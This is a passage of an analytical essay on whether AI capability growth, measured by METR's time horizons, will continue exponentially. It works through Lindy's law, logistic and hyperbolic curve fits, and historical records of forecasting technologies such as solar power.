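The complaint that the argument is impossible to refute no longer applies once a forecaster names a doubling time, but testing the forecast takes a while. One doubling time from now, an exponential would have grown 2-fold and a logistic curve now at its midpoint would have grown 1.33-fold. METR's intervals are so wide that measuring one new model would not show which curve is right. After three doubling times, the exponential would have grown 8-fold and the logistic curve 1.8-fold, a gap much larger than the noise. A clear test therefore takes about a year at the recent pace and 21 months at the older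 one.

The importance of short-lived growth depends on how many doublings it completes before it stops. The critic's investment at 500% a year, compounded daily, disappoints because it would earn only about 10% in its single week, or a seventh of a doubling. Two more years of the METR trend would be 3.4 doublings at the older pace and six at the recent one, so the time horizon would grow 11-fold or 64-fold.

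### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the simplest rule that gives a probability that the trend will last another year or two, which nothing above does. It predicts that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has already lasted. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about predicting the careers of comedians.

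The usual derivation comes from J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, who thought of it on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having arrived in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's existence was over and the other three quarters would last 24 years. If he was at the end of it, only a quarter remained, or two years and eight months. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between those two lengths of time, and it came down 20 years later.

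To get the general rule, call the thing's age a and its total duration T. If the moment of asking is random, a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least x more years if T is at least a + x, which is the same as a/T being at most a/(a + x). For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of that is simply a/(a + x):

P(at least x more years | age a) = a/(a + x)

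Setting x equal to a gives a chance of one half, which is Lindy's law. The chance that the remaining time is at least twice the age is one third, and the chance that it is at least three times the age is one quarter. With 95% confidence, the remaining time is between 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, used this 95% interval to estimate that the human species will exist for between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

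Gott's argument also relies on a random moment, but he draws it from a different stretch of time. For a growth trend, that stretch includes only the period before the trend breaks, which builds in the assumption that growth has not yet slowed. Without that assumption, the random-point argument could not support a forecast of the rate.

### Another seven years?

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for someone who regards AI progress as a complete mystery. He counts the current era from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. The law then suggests that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two, since the chance of at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%.

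Seven years is the median, however, and Alexander's phrase "on average" could suggest the mean. Under Gott's rule, the mean is infinite, because the chance of an extremely long duration shrinks too slowly as the duration grows. Ord shows that a version of the law can be designed in which the mean remaining time equals the age, but then the median no longer does. In that version, the chance of at least x more years is the square of Gott's figure. Alexander's 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years comes from Gott's rule, where the median equals the age. Ord's version would give a 40% chance and a median remaining time of 2.9 years.

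The start date matters even more. Alexander describes the forecast as the time since the trend last changed shape, and by some measures it last changed after 2019. Epoch's index sped up after April 2024, and METR's doubling time is shorter for models released since 2024 than for the series as a whole. The table applies Gott's rule as of May 2026 with three start dates. The first is 2017, which Alexander also mentions.

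| Trend counted from | Age | Median remaining time | Chance of ending within two years | 95% range for the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% | 12 weeks to 351 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% | 9 weeks to 273 years |
| April 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% | 19 days to 78 years |

The rows partly describe different events. If the fast growth since 2024 ended, the time horizon might return to doubling every seven months, which would leave the older trend intact. A trend can also end by speeding up. The 50% in the last row is therefore the chance that the recent pace changes in either direction by 2028, not the chance that AI progress stops.

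The two trends are easier to compare when counted in doublings. Gott's rule gives the older trend an 80% chance of lasting the 21 months it needs for an eightfold improvement, and the recent trend a 67% chance of lasting the 12 months it needs. For a thousandfold improvement, the chances are 55% and 38%. By this calculation, the older, slower trend is more likely to reach any given improvement, though it takes much longer.

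Critics of Lindy's law have long complained that it can be unclear when a thing started. A reader commenting on *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, a blog post about the law, asks whether Bach's music, which was obscure until Mendelssohn revived it, is 250 years old or 150. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* counts the problem of defining the thing among the "shallow criticisms" that a more precise claim would resolve. That may be true of bathing machines, the roofed carts in which swimmers used to change at the beach, but for AI a precise claim only makes the disagreement visible. People who accept the law and all the data can still put the chance of a break within two years at 18% or at 50%, depending on the start date they choose.

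### When the age is already known

Caves, a physicist, found a more basic fault in the derivation. Gott treats the age as random, but he applies the rule to things whose age he knows. Roughly half of all things in progress at a given moment are in the first half of their existence. This is almost trivial, and it doesn't imply that a particular thing of known age has an even chance of lasting as long again.

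Once the age is known, the forecast should depend on how common longer durations are among comparable things:

P(at least x more years | age a) = Q(a + x)/Q(a)

Here Q(t) is the share of comparable trends that last at least t years. If 100 such trends lasted seven years and 60 of them lasted at least nine, the chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts two more years is 60%, even if Gott's rule gives a different figure.

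The two formulas can give absurdly different answers. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old woman an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Caves offered two-to-one odds on what Gott's rule treats as an even chance, but Gott declined. In a follow-up paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won $6,000.

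Gott replied that his rule applied to a random dog from the list. The rule had also done well in tests. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% range. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* a success rate of about 94.5% for 313 world leaders who were in power on the same day.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Ord proves that if you guess at every moment of a thing's existence that it will last as long again as it already has, you will guess too high exactly as often as too low. This is true of any set of lifespans, even human ones. Gott's test came close to this, since he took whatever plays were running and whatever leaders were in power on one day, regardless of age. But the rule can still give bad guesses in individual cases, usually far too low for a child and far too high for a pensioner.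 The AI trend, like each of the dogs, is a single case with a known age.

Gott's rule does hold for a known age if durations of 8 to 16 years are half as common as durations of 4 to 8 years, durations of 16 to 32 years are half as common as those of 8 to 16, and so on. Caves shows that someone who knows of no natural time scale for the thing has a reason to assume this pattern, because it looks the same whether time is measured in minutes or centuries. He accepts the rule only in that situation. With AI, a forecaster can identify several time scales, such as the time it takes to build a data centre. Alexander would not disagree, since he thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process. He offers Lindy's law to people who dismiss models of the process and have no alternative.

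The philosopher Elliott Sober would not use the rule even then. He wrote that if you have no data, you should go out and get some. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find this unhelpful for someone who has to make a judgment before the data arrive. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two that are erupting. A sign shows that one began a few minutes ago and the other has been going for years. It would be no surprise if the newer eruption stopped while the visitor watched, but a remarkable coincidence if the older one did. Monton and Kierland conclude that greater age is often evidence of a longer future, even where Gott's exact probabilities don't apply.

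I find it hard to see how anyone could use this weaker principle to defend 22%.

 It favours a seven-year-old trend over a seven-month-old one and leaves the size of the advantage open.

Monton and Kierland also explain when something's age is no evidence of how long it will last. A wedding guest should not conclude, one minute after the vows, that the marriage will probably be over within the hour. The guest came to see the marriage begin, so the moment is not random. The moment when people ask about an AI trend may not be random either. People tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has gone on long enough to attract attention, which would make the remaining time shorter than Gott's rule suggests. They also get excited about new technologies early on, which would make it longer. It is unclear which effect is stronger here.

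### An unknown risk of ending each year

Ord also derives Lindy's law without assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending each year, but we don't know what that risk is. Our estimate of the risk falls each year the trend continues, because a trend with a high risk would probably have ended already. The actual risk stays the same. If all values of the risk up to some maximum are equally likely at the start, the chance of lasting at least t years becomes proportional to 1/t for large t, which again gives Gott's formula.

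Laplace worked out a version of this in 1814, using an urn containing an unknown mix of black and white balls. If you draw n white balls in a row, putting each back before the next draw, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). If each of the seven years of the AI trend since 2019 counts as a white ball, the chance of a break in the eighth year is one in nine. The chance of a break within two years is 20%, close to Alexander's 22%.

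This derivation suits the AI trend better than Gott's does, because it starts from a known age. It also shows that the law assumes the risk could be very close to zero. If the risk is certainly above some minimum, very long durations become much less likely than the law implies, and the law gradually stops working. Long durations are hard to believe for an exponential trend anyway. Gott's rule gives the trend since 2019 a one-in-four chance of lasting at least another 21 years. At seven months per doubling, that is 36 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 70 billion. The money and electricity behind the trend are certainly limited, even if the time horizon itself has no upper limit, as Kwa argues. Ord advises caution with the law's extreme forecasts, and Alexander's two-year figure is safer in this respect than any claim about the distant future.

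The estimate also depends on the reference class. Ord points out that radioactive isotopes as a group follow Lindy's law, because the ones that decay quickly soon disappear and leave the stable ones behind. No single isotope follows it, since an atom's chance of decaying in the next hour doesn't depend on its age. For someone who knows only that AI progress is "a technological trend", the trend's age is informative, as it would be for an unidentified isotope. Its age adds less information as they learn more about what sustains this particular trend.

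Ord shows that a form of the law holds even if the annual risk rises steadily, for example with the square of the age. It fails if the risk rises exponentially, as people's risk of dying does in later life. An exponential trend could have the same problem. If every doubling in capability takes a fixed multiple of the money, chips and electricity that the last one took, the trend uses up the available supply at an exponential rate, and the risk of a break might rise just as quickly. Seven years of growth would then be much weaker evidence that the trend will last another seven.

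## Can the data show where the curve will flatten?

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age. Forecasters can also fit an s-curve to the measurements, but the early part of an s-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an s-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that AI had passed its inflection point eight months earlier. METR has since measured models far above the ceiling that their curve implies. The fit went wrong partly because of how the researchers measured errors, but a better method would not have found the ceiling from such early data either.

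### Why the early curve hides the ceiling

If E is the value that a quantity would have reached on its original exponential, the logistic formula gives

y = E × (1 - y/L)

The curve is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below. This gap is the only sign of the ceiling in the data.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles with every step. After six steps it is 60 if the ceiling is 1,000, and 64 if the ceiling is 10,000 or if there is no ceiling. A tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the value by about 6%. After ten steps, the curve with the lower ceiling has reached 506 and is easy to tell apart from the other two. Those are at 929 and 1,024, and still differ by 9%.

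METR's intervals for a single model often extend a factor of two in each direction, and a logistic curve doesn't fall that far below an exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Averaging over many models reduces the error. But the forecaster also has to estimate the curve's growth rate and timing from the same data, and a curve with a low ceiling and slightly faster growth has almost the same early points as one with a high ceiling and slower growth.

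In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical data over 22 years. He and Alain Debecker also studied the errors in such fits systematically, making some 35,000 fits to simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Its tables give the uncertainty in the ceiling, the pace and the date, depending on how noisy the data are and how long a period they cover. Their rule of thumb applies to data that cover at least half of the s-curve, with an error below 10% on each point. The errors on METR's data points are far larger than that, and nobody can tell whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

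### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the US population

Census counts are far more precise than time horizons, so the US population is an easier test. *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (Pearl and Reed, 1920) fitted a logistic curve to the 13 counts from 1790 to 1910. The final curve has a ceiling of 197.27 million and an inflection point in 1914. The 1910 count of 92 million is 47% of that ceiling, so if the ceiling was right, the data covered almost half of the curve.

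In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared the curve with three later censuses, then fitted a new curve to data that included them. The table compares both curves with the census counts, in millions of people. The counts from 1950 onwards come from *U.S. Population Data*, a handout from Texas A&M University.

| Year | Census count | Curve fitted in 1920 | Curve fitted in 1940 |
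|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |
| Ceiling | – | 197.3 | 184.0 |

The 1920 curve stayed within 4% of the census for four decades, but the population then passed the curve's ceiling and was 43% above it by 2000. The 1940 curve used thirty more years of data but had an even lower ceiling, so its estimate was worse. Pearl and colleagues thought that both curves fitted all 16 counts very well and declined to say which would be closer in 1950. The Texas handout also includes a logistic fit to the counts up to 2000, with a ceiling of 442.5 million.

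Pearl and Reed wrote in their 1920 paper that fitting a curve to data cannot demonstrate the law that produced the data (reprinted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). They expected a true law of population growth to hold only if no "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" intervened. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the curve's predicted ceiling much less useful, because a forecaster rarely knows in advance whether circumstances will change.

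Even so, their s-curve was much better than an exponential. The population grew by 21% between 1900 and 1910. Three more decades at that rate would have brought it to 163 million in 1940, which is 24% too high, whereas the s-curve was less than 4% too high. Pearl and Reed could make a better prediction because the census counts already showed growth slowing, from 35% in the 1790s to 21% in the most recent decade. METR's data show no such slowdown, since the doubling times have become shorter.

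### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models that were the best available at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, pace and date to minimise its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured horizons. The fitted curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. They give no unit, but only minutes suit horizons of this size, which would make the typical error about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

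Ge and colleagues draw the ceiling on a chart without stating its value, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. A straight line between them gives about 114 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so the ceiling is about 230 minutes, or a little under four hours.

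They offered this to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not as a forecast to rely on, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledge that their curves have more parameters than METR's and that, like METR, they judged their curves on the same data they had used to fit them. The later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still disclaims a rigorous forecast and now also calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts about AI.

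### Minutes or logarithms

Most of the s-curve's advantage comes from how the error was measured. METR fitted its exponential as a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon, which minimises proportional errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their s-curve to the horizon itself, in minutes, and then compared the two curves by their errors in minutes. An exponential fitted the same way would have scored better than 339.93. Ge and colleagues concede that this difference in fitting makes the comparison unfair.

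Squared errors in minutes also give the newest models nearly all the weight. The table shows how much three hypothetical errors would count on each scale.

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 at 10.8 minutes instead of 5.4 | 29 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 at 10% above its 138 minutes | 190 | 0.002 |

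When error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as a tenfold miss on GPT-2. A curve fitted this way in practice fits the models released since late 2024, and even very large misses on earlier models barely affect it.

Ge and colleagues point out that the models since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, lie on the nearly straight middle part of their s-curve. But an s-curve is straightest at its inflection point, so if the heavily weighted points rise by similar amounts, the fit will tend to put the inflection point among them. On the original suite, the horizon's growth in minutes slowed during 2025, from about five minutes a week between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to less than three between o3 and GPT-5. This is very weak evidence of a turning point, because the error on each model is up to a factor of two.

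Someone who wants to know whether progress has slowed recently has reason to care more about recent models. But an ordinary least-squares fit to time horizons in minutes treats the errors as about equally large for every model, while METR's errors are proportional. Being wrong by a factor of two means a couple of seconds for GPT-2 and more than two hours for GPT-5. Logarithms suit proportional errors, and a forecaster can still focus on recent progress by fitting the logarithms of recent models only. METR has done this and found a shorter doubling time.

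This probably explains why Ge and colleagues disagree with METR. They write that METR fitted an s-curve and found an inflection point far in the future, but the current version of METR's paper contains no such fit. Kwa and colleagues explain in an appendix that they had only 12 frontier models and that a two-parameter exponential already fit with an R² of at least 0.96, so they expected curves with more parameters to overfit the noise. Without any sign of levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict" a plateau.

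However, fitting a logistic curve to the logarithms would probably give the result that Ge and colleagues attribute to METR. Every logistic curve bends downwards on a logarithmic scale, but METR's points bend slightly upwards. The best-fitting logistic curve therefore has an extremely distant ceiling and is almost the same as METR's straight line.

### The models that came next

METR had measured a model above the implied ceiling before the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite but is not among the 15 models in the fit. METR's confidence interval for it was wide enough to include the ceiling, so this result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling.

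METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the larger suite, where o3 and GPT-5 also have longer horizons, 121 and 214 minutes. If the inflection point is still 6 June 2025, the ceiling on the larger suite is about 5.4 hours. The table compares that ceiling with the horizons a forecaster would have predicted for February 2026 by extending GPT-5's horizon six months at several doubling times.

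| Forecast or measurement for February 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025 | at most 5.4 hours |
| GPT-5 extended, doubling every 7 months | 6.5 hours |
| GPT-5 extended, doubling every 131 days (METR's fit to models since 2023) | 9.3 hours |
| GPT-5 extended, doubling every 89 days (METR's fit to models since 2024) | 14.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, before METR's correction | about 14.5 hours |
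| Claude Opus 4.6, after the correction | 12 hours |

Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice the ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview's, at 16 hours or more, is about three times the ceiling. METR's least favourable treatment of the data lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, just below the ceiling. But the same treatment might also shorten the horizons of o3 and GPT-5, which would lower the ceiling too.

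On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". He reproduces a chart that compares the next model released with the fitted curve.

The jibe is fair, but the episode does not vindicate the seven-month doubling time either. After six months, that forecast is only about an hour from the s-curve's ceiling, and METR's measurement is roughly twice as high as both. The s-curve failed this early because progress was faster than the long-run trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, METR's measurement errors would have been too large for it to distinguish the two forecasts by February 2026.

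### Several s-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which has a better rationale than the single s-curve and is harder to dismiss. They think that two technologies produced the progress in METR's data. One is the base model, which improved as developers used more data and built larger models. The other is reasoning, the practice of training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024. They multiply the two:

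horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own s-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each term contributes. In the fitted version, the base term passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning term was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, the base curve was already flattening when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall trend going.

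The two-part model has a mean squared error of 203.69, lower than the 339.93 of METR's exponential but far higher than the error of the single s-curve. When Ge and colleagues let both parts grow exponentially instead, the error rose to 2,874.67, which they take as a sign that s-curves are more plausible within this model. I would not put much weight on that number. METR's plain exponential is a limiting case of the version with two exponentials, so that version could have come very close to METR's error. Its error was more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' successes and failures on the tasks, then scored it on something else.

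They support the general idea with a theorem about the product of several logistic curves that have the same pace and evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every component grows exponentially, so the product does too, and faster. Each time a component flattens, it stops contributing to the product's growth, which slows. Once the last component has passed its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple. With three components that each double every 12 months at first, the product would double about every four months, then every six, then every 12, and then level off.

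The theorem shows how a technology can keep growing for a long time while its individual components flatten one after another. It cannot show that AI is about to flatten, because the product levels off only if there is a last component, which Ge and colleagues assume. If researchers add a new component whenever an old one flattens, growth continues. Ge and colleagues accept this, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning.

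Growth in the theorem's model can also only slow down, whereas the time horizon has grown faster since 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can reproduce this speedup because reasoning switches on partway through and its contribution can start close to zero. The theorem omits both features, so it applies to a simpler model.

Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence against the two-part model than against the single s-curve. The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026 and diverge only afterwards, so both were too low in February. Under the two-part model, better reasoning could at most double the horizon from its June 2026 level, and the base, already past its inflection point, could at most double it once more. Without a further breakthrough, the horizon could therefore never reach four times that level.

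METR's task suite cannot test this prediction, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Epoch's index was still rising at about its usual pace in September 2026. This is evidence against a sudden stop, but it covers only the first few months.

### Hyperbolic curves

Some people fit METR's data with a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than any exponential and reaches infinity on a particular date. The simplest version is

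h = A / (t1 - t)

where h is the time horizon, A is a constant and t1 is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. A curve like this arises if the growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached, as it might if better AI speeds up AI research. An infinite horizon is not absurd in itself, since Kwa expects an AI system as general as a person to have one. The question is whether the data can give the date.

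The simplest hyperbola fits the data badly. If it passes through GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5's of 138 minutes in August 2025, it reaches infinity in mid-September 2025, five weeks after the release of GPT-5. It also gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes, when METR measured two seconds.

A more flexible version raises the bracket to a power, which makes the curve gentler and postpones the date. Squaring the bracket moves the date to March 2026, which has also passed. As the power increases further, the date moves into the future and the curve fitted to the data approaches an exponential.

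A logistic curve also approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises. A logistic or a hyperbola fitted in the same way as the exponential can therefore always match the exponential's fit, and will usually improve on it slightly. A small improvement is no evidence of a ceiling or of a date when the curve reaches infinity, particularly with 12 or 15 models. The choice of scale also matters, because a hyperbola fitted in minutes has an unfair advantage over METR's line when the two are compared in minutes, just as the s-curve did.

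On a logarithmic scale, METR's data support an upward bend somewhat more than a downward one. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half the figure for the whole period. But the data so far would look much the same whether growth was hyperbolic or had sped up once, from one doubling every seven months to one every three or four. After a single speed-up, growth would stay exponential at the new rate, while a hyperbola would soon be far above it. The date at which a hyperbola would become infinite is as hard to estimate from these data as the height of a ceiling.

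### How early a slowdown would show

A forecaster can watch for a longer doubling time instead of estimating the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the doubling time is 25% longer than it was at the start by the time the quantity reaches a fifth of its ceiling.

METR's original estimate of the doubling time had an interval of roughly 19% on either side, even with six years of data. A recent slowdown would affect only the last few models, so an estimate of the new doubling time would be much less certain, and a 25% increase would be hard to distinguish from noise. On a logistic curve, the inflection point would by then be only two of the original doubling times away, or eight months at the recent pace. Even if AI progress slows that gradually, researchers would probably not be sure of the slowdown until around the inflection point.

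## How extrapolations have fared, in other technologies and in AI

If a slowdown is hard to see in the data until it is well under way, a forecaster has to ask how often steady trends have continued in the past. Caves's formula for a trend of known age requires this information. Single examples are a poor guide, since anyone can find one technology that kept growing and another that stopped. Applying one forecasting rule to many technologies and adding up the errors is a better test.

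### Forecasting the cost of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data to test forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they forecast later costs using only the six most recent years of data available at the time. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

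Their rule is that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Without the shocks, costs would fall exponentially.

METR fits a straight line through the logarithms instead, which treats every deviation from the line as temporary. A random walk treats deviations as permanent, so after a bad year the forecaster starts from the new, higher cost and projects the same rate of decline from there. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

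Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has estimated μ from a short record. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in μ. They are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the record m. At longer horizons, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of this formula, in multiples of K.

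| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The real errors grew over time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. With a correction for this, the formula matched the errors well over all 20 years.

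Solar panels show how wide the resulting ranges are. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a two-in-three chance that it lies between 5 and 42 cents. It also gives about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

The direction of the errors matters more to the s-curve argument than their size. If exponential trends usually flattened soon after someone noticed them, costs would tend to fall less than forecast. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency of this kind in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but they had far fewer records long enough to test this.

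They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. In their linear fit, a technology whose costs fall by 7% a year has typical yearly shocks of about 7%, and each extra percentage point of yearly improvement raises the typical shock by about three quarters of a point.

However, the sample probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant decline over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Chemicals also make up 39 of the remaining 53, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of many raw materials. Farmer and Lafond also measured unit costs rather than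 capabilities. They chose unit costs because these can be compared across technologies, and their early work suggested that production deviates from exponential growth more systematically than cost does.

### Smooth curves against steps

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested forecasts of performance for 25 technologies in six markets, using measures such as lamp brightness per watt, printer resolution and the energy that car batteries store per kilogram. For each technology, the study recorded the best performance of any product on sale, then tested how well several models could predict the last five years from the earlier data.

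The researchers tested several models, including an exponential curve, a logistic curve and one that predicted no change. Their own model assumes that a technology improves in sudden steps of irregular size, at irregular intervals. They ran most of the models twice, the second time with extra information such as the technology's age and its number of competitors. The table shows the median error across the technologies, on a logarithmic scale where 0.45 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.6 and 0.20 means it was off by a factor of about 1.2.

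| Model | Median error, performance data only | Median error, with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic s-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The s-curve predicted better than the exponential when both models used only performance data, which supports those who expect exponentials to bend. But the s-curve did slightly worse than predicting no change, and its advantage over the exponential disappeared once both models used the extra information. Most of these technologies did not follow either curve closely enough for it to be much use in predicting over five years.

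Extrapolation did much worse here than in Farmer and Lafond's study, and the choice of technologies explains a good part of the difference. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that were clearly improving, while Sood and colleagues included mature ones such as the incandescent bulb, on sale since 1879. They estimate an average wait of almost 20 years between improvements in the bulb, compared with 15 months for magnetic storage such as hard disks. "No change" is therefore a very good forecast for the bulb over a five-year test.

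AI models are at the fast end of this range, since developers release a better one every few months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and a forecast of no change from there would have been wrong by a factor of 12 a year later. Still, progress in most of these markets came in jumps, so the smoothness of METR's line is not a law of technology.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

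The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is the best-known example of a forecaster that expected a slowdown too early. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios for the growth of solar power. According to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), the 2010 edition implied that the world would have about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2017. The actual figure was 402 gigawatts.

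The agency kept repeating the error. A chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra shows each year's scenario as a nearly flat line that starts from the latest, higher level of installations. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the baseline scenario in the 2018 edition had yearly installations falling steadily until 2035. The world installed about 99 GW in 2017 and, by the IEA's count, 634 GW in 2025.

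The IEA responds that critics misread the *Outlook*, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. It has since repeated this, adding in a later edition, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, that the scenarios are meant to inform decision-makers, not to predict what they will do.

This defence of the flat lines is fair in principle, since a scenario that assumes no new policies can show less growth than the agency expects. It fails in practice, the energy researcher Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, because the scenario on Hoekstra's chart assumes that governments renew their current policies when they expire. Solar had grown exponentially for years under such policies, so renewing them should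 have meant more growth, but the scenarios showed growth stopping at once.

The agency could also have known that solar panels had become 20–25% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production. Even at a constant 100 GW of installations a year, roughly what the scenarios assumed, the world's total capacity would have grown sixfold in the 20 years after 2017. That is about two and a half doublings, enough to roughly halve the price, which should raise demand. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power an electricity grid can take.

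Two further facts count against the defence. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the scenarios with the most ambitious policies vastly underestimated solar growth. The IEA also publishes a five-year renewables outlook that it does call a forecast. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, found that the growth expected in this outlook had risen by three quarters in two years. Part of that increase came from new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which nobody could have expected the IEA to foresee.

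Extrapolating the exponential would also have been wrong. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's average growth since 1983, 42.5% a year, and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, though they stressed that this was only an extrapolation. On the same assumptions, the share in 2025 would have been about 11%. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* reports that solar generated around 9% of the world's electricity that year. Since electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use, this is a little under 4% of all energy. The extrapolation was therefore about three times too high after 12 years, while the IEA's 2010 scenario was almost five times too low after seven years.

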